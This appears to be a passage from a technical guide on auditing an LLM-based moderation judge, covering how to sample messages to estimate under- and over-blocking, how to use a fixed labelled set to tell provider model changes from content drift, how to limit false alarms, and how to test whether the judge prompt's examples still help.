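Netflix's judge never triggered an alert during a five-week trial, so the trial didn't test the response to one. But reviewers noticed problems that the scores didn't show, such as explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem keeps coming up, the writing experts revise the guidelines. Netflix tunes this judge by rewriting its grading rules, not by adding examples.

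A forum needs far more than 300 messages to measure under-blocking. In the running example, 30 of the 9,536 messages allowed each day are misses. The operator would have to check about 3,200 randomly chosen allowed messages to find ten misses on average, and about 5,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least ten. If the operator finds ten in 3,200, the 95% interval is about 14 to 55 misses a day, which puts under-blocking between roughly 8% and 25%. Every apparent miss still needs a second, blind label.

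Over-blocking is much easier to measure. In a random sample of 200 blocked messages, about 127 will be harmless, which gives an interval of 263 to 325 wrong blocks a day, or 2.7% to 3.3% of harmless messages.

Sampling allowed messages by the judge's score, meaning the probability it gives to "block" or the share of "block" verdicts over several runs, can reduce the labeling needed to find misses. Suppose the 1,000 allowed messages with the highest scores contain 24 of the day's 30 misses. Finding ten misses would then take about 420 labels from that group, instead of 3,200 from all allowed messages. But this sample doesn't measure the six misses among the other 8,536 messages, where the judge was confident and wrong. Labeling 400 random messages from the top group and 800 from the rest, 1,200 in total, estimates total misses about as precisely as labeling 2,300 drawn at random from all allowed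 messages.

The saving depends on how well the score ranks the misses, and patches can make that ranking worse. If lenient examples cause the judge to miss a threat, they have probably lowered the threat's score as well. Scores from the unpatched prompt avoid this problem but require an extra run for each message. Targeted sampling doesn't always help, either. When Jiapeng Li concentrated an audit of 80 tasks on those where the judge's verdicts on two agents differed, the interval was no narrower than with random sampling.

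### Finding out what changed

Besides the fresh sample, the operator should keep a fixed set of labelled messages and run the judge on it every week. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) used such a set to tell a changed judge from changed content. The messages and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can move its average score. When the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

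A fixed set can't reveal new kinds of content, so the operator also needs to test the judge on fresh messages. If the judge gets worse on the fixed set while the prompt stays the same, the provider has probably changed the model. If it gets worse only on fresh messages, the content or the reviewers have changed. Neither test will reveal a policy change that nobody has told the reviewers about.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. Yitao Li found that a common method, which repeats a test at the 5% level with every new observation, raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Even one independent test a week at that level would have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. A cut-off of 0.001 reduces this to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. If misses double from ten in one week's sample to 20 in the next, the p-value is only about 0.10.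 It makes sense to treat a p-value below 0.05 as a reason to draw another sample, and to change the prompt only if the second sample shows the same change.

### Removing examples to see whether they still help

A removal test compares the current prompt with one that has fewer examples, using the same labelled messages. No published study seems to have tried such a test on a judge patched over many rounds, so the advice here is based on reasoning.

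The simplest version drops every example at once. It needs one extra run of the judge per message and shows whether the list still reduces over-blocking or under-blocking. It is worth doing every few months and after every change of model. If the judge does as well without the examples, the operator can delete the list and start a new one from the judge's current mistakes.

Dropping one pair at a time shows which pairs matter. With ten pairs and 400 messages, this takes 4,000 runs, plus 400 for the full list. A single pair will change few verdicts on a general sample, so the test set should include extra messages like the ones the pair was meant to fix. With ten tests, one pair may look important by chance, so the operator should confirm any surprising result on new messages.

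When two pairs correct the same mistake, removing either one may show no effect, because the other still prevents it. If the operator concludes that both are useless and deletes them, the mistake comes back. The safe procedure is to remove one pair and rerun the tests with the shorter list before deciding about the next.
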